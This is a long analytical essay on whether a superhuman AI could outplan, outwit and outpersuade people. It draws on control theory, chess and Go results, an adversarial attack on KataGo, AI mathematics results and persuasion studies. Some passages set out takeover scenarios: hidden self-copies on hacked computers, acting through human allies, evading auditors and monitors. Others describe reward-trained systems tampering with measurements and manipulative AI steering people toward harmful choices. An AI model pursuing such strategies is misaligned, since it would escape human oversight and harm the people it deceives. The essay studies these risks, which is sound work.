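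Others may trust people more than an AI. Another commenter argued that humans with AI advisers would beat an equally capable independent AI, because others would consider them less dangerous and cooperate with them more willingly. That trust helps only if the AI has to reveal itself, and the AI would have a good reason to work through human allies.

An AI might not need a long-range strategy. A commenter suggested that if its advantage lies in short-term work, it will make short, simple plans that use this advantage, such as breaking into as many computers as possible and running hidden copies of its own software on them. A reader of Barak's blog argued that the AI has to find only one strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none does. The limits of prediction offer little protection against short plans, so people would have to rely on their own short-term systems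 being good enough at defence.

Those systems would also have to be reliable. One commenter observed that ChatGPT often fails to do what its users want, so giving both sides the same tool may not make them equal. Another comment describes how training could make the problem worse. Suppose a company trains a programming system by running its code and rewarding good results. This produces better code than judging the code by reading it, but it also rewards the system for hiding faults or tampering with the measurements. If the company later discovers the tampering and trains against it, the system may learn to avoid only the kinds that people eventually notice. To do this it has to care about what happens long after the task is finished, so an attempt to build a short-term assistant could produce a system with long-term goals.

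Barak and Edelman think this sort of accident is unlikely. They argue that a system trained to do well at each task separately has no reason to sacrifice one task for later ones. Their example is GPT-3, which learned to predict one token at a time. A model maximizing its total score over a long passage could have written "blah" again and again, accepting a few bad predictions at the start to make all the later ones easy, but GPT-3 didn't do this. This is fair evidence about systems that learn purely by prediction, but weaker evidence about systems that companies reward for results in the world and retrain whenever something goes wrong.

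People may also build long-term systems on purpose. In a discussion of *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay against AI doom, one participant argued that companies will want AIs that can run a multinational corporation, and that this takes much the same abilities as taking control over people, including engineering, research and managing large organisations. The reply was that an AI would have to be close to the best in all these areas at once, which hardly any human is. As with the Swedish executives, this uses the distribution of abilities among people as a guide to machines. Even if Barak and Edelman are right that AI executives would be only slightly better than human ones, companies might want them because they would improve profits slightly or cost much less.

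## Can a planner succeed in a world it cannot predict?

Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy apply mainly to plans that somebody has to work out in full before starting, such as an order to sail on one compass bearing for thirty days and then turn north. A navigator who can measure the ship's position checks it every day and sets the next day's course accordingly. Observing results as a plan unfolds and using them to correct the next action is called feedback. It means she only has to forecast one day at a time instead of all thirty in advance.

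Suppose a planner starts with an error of 0.1%, and the error doubles at every step. After ten steps it has grown 1,024-fold, to just over 100%, and a fixed plan has failed. A planner that measures the error at every step and corrects it back to 0.1% never drifts beyond 0.2%, however long the plan is. For a fixed plan to last 1,000 steps, the starting error would have to be less than one part in 2^1000, which means measuring the starting state to about 300 decimal places, while a planner that corrects at every step needs only three.

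More generally, if errors grow at rate r and the planner cuts them back to size d at intervals of τ, the largest drift is

d × e^(rτ)

The error grows exponentially, as it does in a forecast, but its size now depends on the time between corrections rather than the length of the plan. Correcting every fifth step would let the error reach 3.2%, and correcting every tenth would be no better than the fixed plan.

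### How much does the planner have to know?

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, worked out the least information a controller needs to keep a system stable. In their model, each step multiplies the error by *a* and adds a random shock, and the controller subtracts a correction. The controller learns about the error only through one of *M* possible messages per step. The smallest *M* that keeps the typical error from growing without limit is *a* rounded down to a whole number, plus one.

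If a is 1.5, the controller needs only two possible messages, such as yes and no. Suppose it knows that the error lies within a certain range. Learning whether the error is positive or negative halves the range, which then grows to 75% of its original width, plus a little for the shock. If a is 2, the halved range doubles back to its original width and the shock widens it further, so the controller needs three possible messages.

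Engineers call the general result the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum information needed per step as the logarithm of the growth factor, summed over every unstable direction. For an error that doubles each step, this is one bit per step, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps. A fixed plan of that length needs about the same total, since 300 decimal digits contain roughly 1,000 bits. A planner with feedback therefore still needs the information but can collect it along the way. The theorem is for linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes. In nonlinear systems, holding the system at a point is a fundamentally different problem from keeping it within a region, and this formula no longer covers both.

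To handle occasional large shocks, Kostina and colleagues have the controller check periodically whether the error is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the system again. This works because their controller can make corrections of any size, so it can recover from any error. Real planners can only make limited corrections. Suppose errors double each step and the largest possible correction is 1% per step. An error of 0.4% doubles to 0.8%, and the planner removes it. An error of 1.5% doubles to 3%, falls to 2% after the correction, doubles to 4%, and keeps growing however much the planner knows.

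### Steering a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, a tiny push can have a large effect, just as a tiny error can. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) turned this into a practical method in *Controlling Chaos*. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating cycles it could follow, but all of them are unstable, so it soon leaves any cycle it approaches. Their method is to choose a cycle that performs well and keep the system on it with small adjustments.

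A simpler example than theirs shows how. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces x with 3.9 × x × (1 − x). The results look random, but 0.7436 leads back to 0.7436. Near that value, any deviation almost doubles and changes sign at each step. From 0.7446, the next numbers would be 0.7417 and 0.7472, and the sequence would soon look random again. But raising 3.9 to 3.91 for one step takes 0.7446 to 0.7436.

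The controller needs a quantity it can adjust and measurements frequent enough to catch each deviation before it grows too large. It also needs an estimate of how strongly the next value responds to an adjustment. Ott and colleagues showed that this estimate can come from past measurements, without the equations that govern the system. The adjustments are too small to pull the system in from a distance, so the controller does nothing until the system comes close to the chosen cycle. The wait is unpredictable, and halving the largest permitted adjustment more than doubles its average length. In a simulation with random noise, the system stayed near the cycle most of the time but occasionally burst away from it. Within months, experimenters successfully applied the method to a physical system, which they switched between two cycles at will.

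In their review *Controlling Chaos*, Ott and Spano (1995) call it paradoxical that the same sensitivity to small changes rules out long-range prediction and allows control by tiny disturbances. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used small pushes to bring a chaotic system to a chosen target quickly, even with noise, at least when a single number nearly describes the system's state. *Control of chaos and its relevancy to spacecraft steering* applies such techniques to moving spacecraft between orbits with little energy.

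So a system that nobody can predict may still be controllable, but the successes come from systems with few variables, including one that is easy to adjust. In a lecture on the weather around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann promised prediction of every stable process and control of every unstable one, according to a summary by the physicist Freeman Dyson that Gwern quotes. Weather forecasts have improved enormously since then, but control of the weather has hardly begun. AI Impacts mentions cloud seeding as a partial success, and adds that anyone steering the weather would have to change the inputs daily as new uncertainties grew. An economy or a government is harder still to control in one respect, because people may respond differently to a small intervention once they notice who is behind it.

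### Plans that need less foresight

A planner can often avoid the unpredictable part of a problem, as good pinball players do when they keep the ball away from the disks. An exporter that can't forecast exchange rates can bill customers in its own currency. A gardener who builds a greenhouse no longer needs to know the date of the last frost. But the greenhouse protects only against the disturbances its builder had in mind, so it may be useless in a flood.

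Money, skilled staff and spare computers are useful in many possible futures, so it makes sense to gather them before knowing which future will arrive. It also helps to put off decisions that are hard to reverse. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and will bring in $180 million if demand turns out strong and $40 million if it is weak, with equal chances. Building it at once gains $10 million on average. If the company can first spend $10 million on a trial that reveals the demand, and then build only if demand is strong, it gains

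0.5 × 80 − 10 = 30

million dollars on average. A perfect forecaster, with no need of the trial, would average $40 million. The trial reduces the value of perfect foresight from $30 million to $10 million.

This suggests how a superhuman planner could succeed without seeing far ahead, but also that people who plan flexibly would be at less of a disadvantage for seeing less far than the machine. Any large advantage for the machine would then have to come from something else, such as noticing problems sooner or finding better corrections. Speed alone is sometimes enough. A robot hand built in Tokyo wins at rock, paper, scissors every time without needing a theory of how people choose. It tracks its opponent's fingers with a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape almost at once.

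Repeated attempts can also make up for poor foresight. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. These figures hold only if a failed attempt doesn't prevent later ones. If each attempt also carries a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the whole effort, it is five times as likely to be the planner's last as it is to succeed. The chance of ever succeeding is then at most about one in six, however many attempts the planner makes.

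### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* explains what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky could not predict either man's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as they do. His belief is a prediction that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport may not know which way the car will turn at the next junction, yet be confident that she will arrive.

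People who fear superhuman AI often argue that they can foresee it defeating humanity without being able to describe how, just as they can foresee Kasparov winning a chess game without being able to name his next move. One commenter on the essay found nothing strange in this kind of prediction and gave the example of a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable because it adjusts the heating to keep it there. Nobody knows when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

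Another commenter objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom by a path that nobody can calculate, and gravity is not intelligent. *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion, adds that many tosses of a fair coin will come out close to half heads. Both examples show that a predictable result is not by itself a sign of intelligence. But the driver can get around obstacles and the ball can't. If a road is closed, the driver takes another, even one that leads away from the airport for a while, whereas a ball that meets a ledge stays on it.

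Such a prediction is reliable only if the goal stays the same and there is room to recover from setbacks. If the driver might stop for lunch, the visitor can no longer count on catching her flight. If the only bridge to the airport closes, a good driver does no better than a bad one. Chess matches show how much recovery can matter. Gwern calculates that the best engine of 2016 would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, ignoring draws, but 99.8% of five-game matches, because it could lose two games and still win the match.

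We also need a reason to think that an AI's ability is sufficient for the task. Kasparov's opponents knew his record, and the rules of chess prevented anyone else from interfering. No AI has a comparable record of winning power over a society. The chess comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed account of the winning moves, but it assumes that the AI is the stronger player.

### Does the argument from chaos prove too much?

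In its simplest form, the argument from chaos goes like this:

1. To carry out ambitious plans, an agent must predict the systems those plans depend on.
2. Many of those systems are chaotic, and no intelligence can predict them for long.
3. Therefore no intelligence, however great, can carry out ambitious plans reliably.

Critics reply that this argument would also rule out human successes such as eradicating smallpox or landing on the Moon. Its weak point is the first premise, because a plan may need only a few predictions and may avoid the chaotic systems or control them.

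Anyone who wants to defend the conclusion for superhuman AI alone must also assume that people have already found most of the world's usable regularities. That assumption must be consistent with the progress nearly everyone still expects from human science, and it must hold for every route to a goal.

The history of discovery counts against the premise, because anyone who had claimed at an earlier date that most of the regularity had been found would have been wrong. But the premise is nearly true for some tasks, such as planning a short route through many cities. A defender could also argue that discoveries now depend more on new instruments and experiments than on cleverer thinking, so a machine would not easily find the remaining regularities quickly. The premise is therefore implausible as a general claim about the world but may hold for particular tasks, and nobody has measured how many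 of those tasks a bid for power would involve.

The critics' reply has limits. Human success took many generations and millions of people. Most of their attempts failed, and people dropped the failures and copied what worked. An AI with similar time and freedom to fail could presumably do as well. But that doesn't show that an AI could succeed in a few years, with few attempts, against opponents trying to stop it.

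### Where feedback fails

A planner can't get feedback faster than the world produces results. In the doubling example, a planner whose measurements arrive ten steps late does no better than one with no measurements. Faster thinking helps only if thinking causes the delay, and an AI running a clinical trial would have to wait for the patients' results like anyone else.

It also depends on seeing what is happening. A planner can't correct an error it doesn't know about, and opponents have good reason to hide their preparations or feed it false reports. Gathering information can also alert them. Someone who tests a bank's defences every night will learn a lot about them, but the bank may notice.

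Opponents use feedback too, so a tiny push has a large, lasting effect only if nobody is correcting for it. Those opponents may not have to be very clever. Suppose an exceptionally intelligent guest works out how to heat a room by moving the furniture. A thermostat will cancel the effect by responding to the temperature, whatever caused it to change. Auditors, courts and network monitors can likewise reverse a change they didn't foresee, provided that they notice it in time and still have the power to act.

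Feedback doesn't help if the first serious error is fatal. The leaders of a failed coup, for example, seldom get to adjust their plan. An AI that would be shut down after one detected attempt would have to succeed the first time, when the limits of prediction are most severe. But people might also have only one chance. If their first failure to contain a superhuman system left them unable to correct it, they couldn't rely on the trial and error that has made most other technologies safe.

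## What have superhuman systems found that people had missed?

If people had already found nearly every strategy that works, a more intelligent planner would have little left to discover. Chess and Go are good tests of this because people have studied them for centuries and every game has a clear result. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. AlphaGo won the game, but it might have won without that move. The surprise shows that experts had missed something, but it doesn't show how much they had missed.

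### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for such knowledge more systematically in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess from the rules. Its neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and they searched these lists for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it carried information missing from human games and a second program could learn it from examples. For each remaining pattern, or "concept", they collected positions that illustrated it and treated AlphaZero's move in each as the solution.

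Four grandmasters then tried these puzzles. Three of them had ratings between 2700 and 2800, among the highest in the world. All four first tried a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before the lesson | Matched it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
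| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages imply that the first three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without the lesson, so the improvement only suggests that the lesson helped. The scores before the lesson are better evidence of headroom above human play, because very strong players missed three-quarters of the moves. However, the positions came from a search for unusual ideas, so the grandmasters would presumably do better in ordinary games.

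In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero took two moves to get it to the same square, because the detour provoked Black into advancing a pawn. White could then later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster saw why the detour was clever after reading a few lines of analysis, so at least part of AlphaZero's advantage was an idea that people could learn. Barak and Edelman, by contrast, had used a queen sacrifice as their example of a strategy that only an enormous tree of moves could explain.

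Rules of thumb may explain why people had missed such ideas. Chess players learn to win back lost material and to avoid moving the pawns in front of their king, and AlphaZero broke both rules when the position justified it. In the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one. Players who follow such rules save time in most positions but miss good moves in others, and people presumably rely on rules of thumb outside chess too.

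### Problems that mathematicians had left open

Mathematics is one test of whether people overlook as much outside games as they do in them. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when formulas built from polynomials can be reversed, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. In August OpenAI announced ten more results from a model called Astra. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of problems posed by Paul Erdős, told Quanta Magazine that such models are dramatically changing how mathematicians do research.

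Announcements like these don't show how often AI succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and had not disclosed how many.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a list of problems fixed in advance to get a proper success rate. Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, 652 of which were listed as open in August 2026. He chose 68 that he considered interesting, difficult and worthy of a paper in a leading journal if a human solved them. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

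GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave it more attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which raised its total to five. The fixed run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Finding the other three solutions cost about $200,000 more, partly because the model retried problems it had already solved.

One of the five, from 1931, was perhaps the oldest of Erdős's open problems. The task is to find n whole numbers such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. Powers of two work. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 produce every total from 1 to 15 exactly once. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best construction people had found, it was about 22% of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra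 proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

Another solution was easier than anyone had expected. In a question about colouring infinite networks, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of network existed. GPT-6 Astra proved that it doesn't, using an elementary argument. The model succeeded in all six attempts, which cost between $47 and $271 each. Since most problems on the list had received a lot of attention, this is good evidence that experts can miss a solution within their reach.

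Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded in September that such breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon". But by 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 hard problems as solved by people and machines, a quarter of the total in about three months. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. They weren't all produced under a fixed budget, so this count cannot replace the original success rate, but it makes it hard to argue that mathematicians had already found nearly everything they could.

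### Why cheap checking matters

In the fixed run, GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of 68 problems, but the failures cost only money, because the proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Such a low success rate is useful only to someone who can tell which answers are correct. If there had been no checker and the model had produced 68 convincing arguments, two of them correct, someone who picked one at random would have had a 3% chance of picking a correct one.

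A program can test chess and Go strategies by playing millions of games and recording who wins. Other mathematicians can likewise check the formulas in the Jacobian counterexample with routine algebra. By 2026 AI systems had also found previously unknown flaws in widely used programs, and a tester can often confirm a suspected flaw by running the program and watching it fail.

Even in mathematics, checking covers only part of the work. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician must still confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, and judge whether the result matters. Translating a proof into Lean can also take a huge amount of work. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated.

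Politics, war and business offer far fewer easy ways to test an idea. A company can show two versions of an advertisement to different customers and count the sales, but it has no such test for a ten-year strategy. An army can rehearse an invasion, but the rehearsal's accuracy depends on its assumptions about the enemy. If an AI proposed a hundred ways to win an election and three of them would work, neither the AI nor the people using it would have a reliable way to tell which three. The results from games and mathematics therefore apply best to parts of a larger plan that someone can test separately, such as breaking into a computer or wording a message.

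The lack of checks affects people as well. Nobody has been able to test political strategies as thoroughly as chess openings, so people may have overlooked more good strategies in politics than in chess. There could be plenty of room to improve on human strategies, but a machine would also find it hard to do so.

### A blind spot in a superhuman player

Even in Go, where checking is easy, a superhuman program can miss something that an amateur would see. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

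In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacking program got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good home equipment.

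The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it plays Go so badly that almost any amateur can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player and one of the paper's authors, learned its strategy from the recorded games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

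KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attack, but Wang and colleagues then trained their program further and won 47% of games against the improved version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences:

| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
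|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against. But Tseng and colleagues trained a different attacker with less than 5% of the computation KataGo had used, and this attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. More search did help. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of recorded games from the project, reports that the same attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

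The ring attack still beat a strong Go program that Tseng and colleagues built around a vision transformer, a kind of neural network that relates distant parts of the board more directly and so might recognize the rings better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined a transformer with the more usual design and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and KataGo's history shows that resisting an old attack is much easier than resisting a new one.

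Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness. A program that practises only against itself never faces an opponent that evaluates the board differently, so it can repeat the same mistake over millions of games. A similar problem could affect an AI that tested its plans on a simulated society. A plan might succeed every time because of an error the AI had built into the simulation.

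So people might be able to defeat a far more capable system by finding its blind spot. But Wang and colleagues had advantages that people might lack in a real conflict. They could consult a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and that copy never learned from its defeats.

### Is one overlooked strategy enough?

KataGo's weakness also supports the people who fear AI. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and apparently none of them had noticed that it would lose a ring of stones. A machine search found a winning strategy that both people and a superhuman program had missed, and the attacker needed only that one. The objection that a reader raised on Barak's blog generalises this, roughly as follows:

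1. People have not found every strategy for gaining power, as their record in games and mathematics suggests.
2. A more intelligent system would search among strategies that people have never considered.
3. The system needs only one that works, while anyone who says that it would fail must show that none does.

The first two premises are plausible. The third is logically correct, since nobody can list every possible strategy and refute each one. But if we required that standard of proof, we could never be reassured about any danger, even from human criminals. A bank robber also needs only one overlooked way into the vault, and the bank can't prove there isn't one. We judge the risk by how hard a way in is to find and use.

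A strategy that looks good on paper must also be feasible with the resources at hand, affordable, and able to go unnoticed until it is too late to stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system thinks of 1,000 strategies that people have missed, and that each has an independent 10% chance of meeting each of these three conditions. Each strategy then has a one in a thousand chance of meeting all three, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the chance for each condition is 5%, that figure falls to 12%, and if it is 20%, at least one success is nearly certain. The argument therefore depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured. The system would also still have to recognise the strategy that works.

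The argument is strongest where an attacker can practise in private on a copy of the target, which is possible with software but not with a parliament. Wang and colleagues practised against their own copy of KataGo, and Pelrine could then beat someone else's bot. Likewise, someone with a copy of a common program can search it for flaws without alerting its users.

### Nobody thought of it, or nobody had the time?

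Some of these discoveries needed a new idea, while others may have needed only someone willing to do the work. Adamczewski and Bloom say many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Mathematicians could have solved them but had little reason to try. By contrast, Quanta Magazine describes a problem that AI solved using a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had been used to solve other important problems.

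It is not always easy to tell which kind of discovery a result is. One of Astra's ten results in August was that "nonsofic groups" exist, algebraic structures that mathematicians had long failed to find. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two less advanced models then proved the same thing in an ordinary chat window. He infers that the obstacle is often just asking the right question and letting the model work. This suggests that some of the ten results did not need Astra's extra ability. But the people who asked the older models already knew the problem was solvable, and might otherwise have given up or never started.

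The distinction affects how much danger greater intelligence would add. A cleverer system may be the only thing that could find a strategy nobody could think of. But if people knew the strategy and only lacked the staff to carry it out, many copies of a moderately capable system would be enough. For example, a government that wanted to read all its citizens' letters has always known how to do it, but lacked enough readers. A machine that could do the job cheaply would not have to be any cleverer than a human reader.

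## Can a more intelligent system persuade people far better than people can?

Outside games and mathematics, most strategies need people's help. For example, a system with no hands or money could still get an experiment done if it could persuade a technician to run it, an investor to pay for it and the system's own auditors to approve it. Persuasion is also easier to test than long-range strategy, because experimenters can ask people what they think before and after a conversation.

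Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion. Their examples are a dog that won't give up its bone and a child who won't part with a toy. The comparison has a weakness, since an adult, unlike a dog, can follow an argument, though adults also have more practice at refusing.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower prediction, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They stress this condition in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute because participants in most tests have little to lose. In one study they criticise, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, or give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly. They also admit that their prediction is imprecise, because they don't know how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience.

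The AI Futures Project argues, as it does about forecasting, that the best human so far is a poor guide to the limit of persuasive ability. It says that someone who had seen only their native village could not have predicted anyone as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

### Larger models, slightly better arguments

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether larger language models are more persuasive. They had 24 models write 720 short messages on American political issues. In a survey, each of 25,982 adults read one of these messages, a message by a human researcher, or nothing, and then rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100.

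Hackenburg and colleagues found that a message from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.8 points. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, whether the model started with one billion parameters or thirty billion. The leading models of the time were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, or than the human researchers. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mostly because they were better at writing coherently and staying on topic. The best models already did this every time, so Hackenburg's team expected larger ones to be only slightly more persuasive.

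However, the earlier experiment tested only single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. The apparent ceiling on persuasion was therefore partly due to the limits of a single short message.

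Scaling still brought small returns. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.6 points to an average effect of 9.4. If that trend continued, doubling the effect would take roughly 800,000 times the computation. Other improvements were much cheaper:

- Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equally large, but had different later training, were 3.5 points apart. That is more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.
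- Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as it could, raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.
- Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. With its help, a small model that anyone can download went from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o.

So a dangerous persuader need not be an especially intelligent system. Someone with a modest budget could improve a small one.

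The more persuasive systems were also less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o relied on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. Models that made more claims tended to make more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the best methods would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

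### Debaters against AI

None of this shows how AI compares with skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited several groups of people and gave them the same task as AI systems from four companies. Each persuader discussed one of ten British policy questions with a stranger by text, typically for 14 minutes. The strangers did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

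| Persuaders | Number of people | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, more than the debaters' lead over ordinary workers. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader, and every estimate was below the AI average.

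Coaching hardly helped the debaters who returned. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by one point, which could easily have been luck.

AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the difference in persuasion was 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

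The machine's advantage therefore looks more like a very fast supply of relevant facts than a deeper understanding of people. Producing 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour is a cognitive ability, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call slow typing a minor human limitation. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster, so they might do better in a spoken debate. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, where a persuader's voice and presence might also count. But much real persuasion now happens in text, where the machine keeps its advantage.

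### Giving money away

People give up little by changing an opinion, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than a comparison group, while people who talked to AI gave about 21p more, an increase more than three times as large.

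This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is not acting against one's interest in the sense they meant, and a year earlier they had rejected a test of this kind that used a larger bonus. They also allowed the human side to work in teams with simple software, whereas these canvassers worked alone and could not paste in prepared answers. But they based their prediction on the claim that skilled people are already close to the limit, which now looks doubtful for persuasion in general. Anyone who still believes that claim about persuading people to act against their own interest has to explain why the limit should be so much lower there.

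We can't settle this question by assuming that AI's effect on people's opinions predicts its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But its effects on attitudes and on behaviour showed no sign of a correlation. A method may therefore be good at changing opinions but poor at getting people to act, or the reverse.

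*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025) provides the closest evidence on whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. In the study, 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with an AI's help. In the financial decisions, 62% of those with a manipulative AI shifted toward a harmful option, compared with 36% of those with a neutral one. For emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict, the figures were 42% and 13%. An AI that used established psychological techniques did no better than one that only had a manipulative aim. These effects are large, but the study compared the manipulative AIs only with a neutral one, so a human con artist might have done just as well.

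### Do the effects last?

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

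The lead had thus shrunk from five or six points to one and a half. Anyone who wanted to keep a population's loyalty for years would have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or become less persuasive. But a brief change of mind is enough when it leads to something that can't be undone, such as casting a vote or giving a password to a thief.

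### Can people learn to resist?

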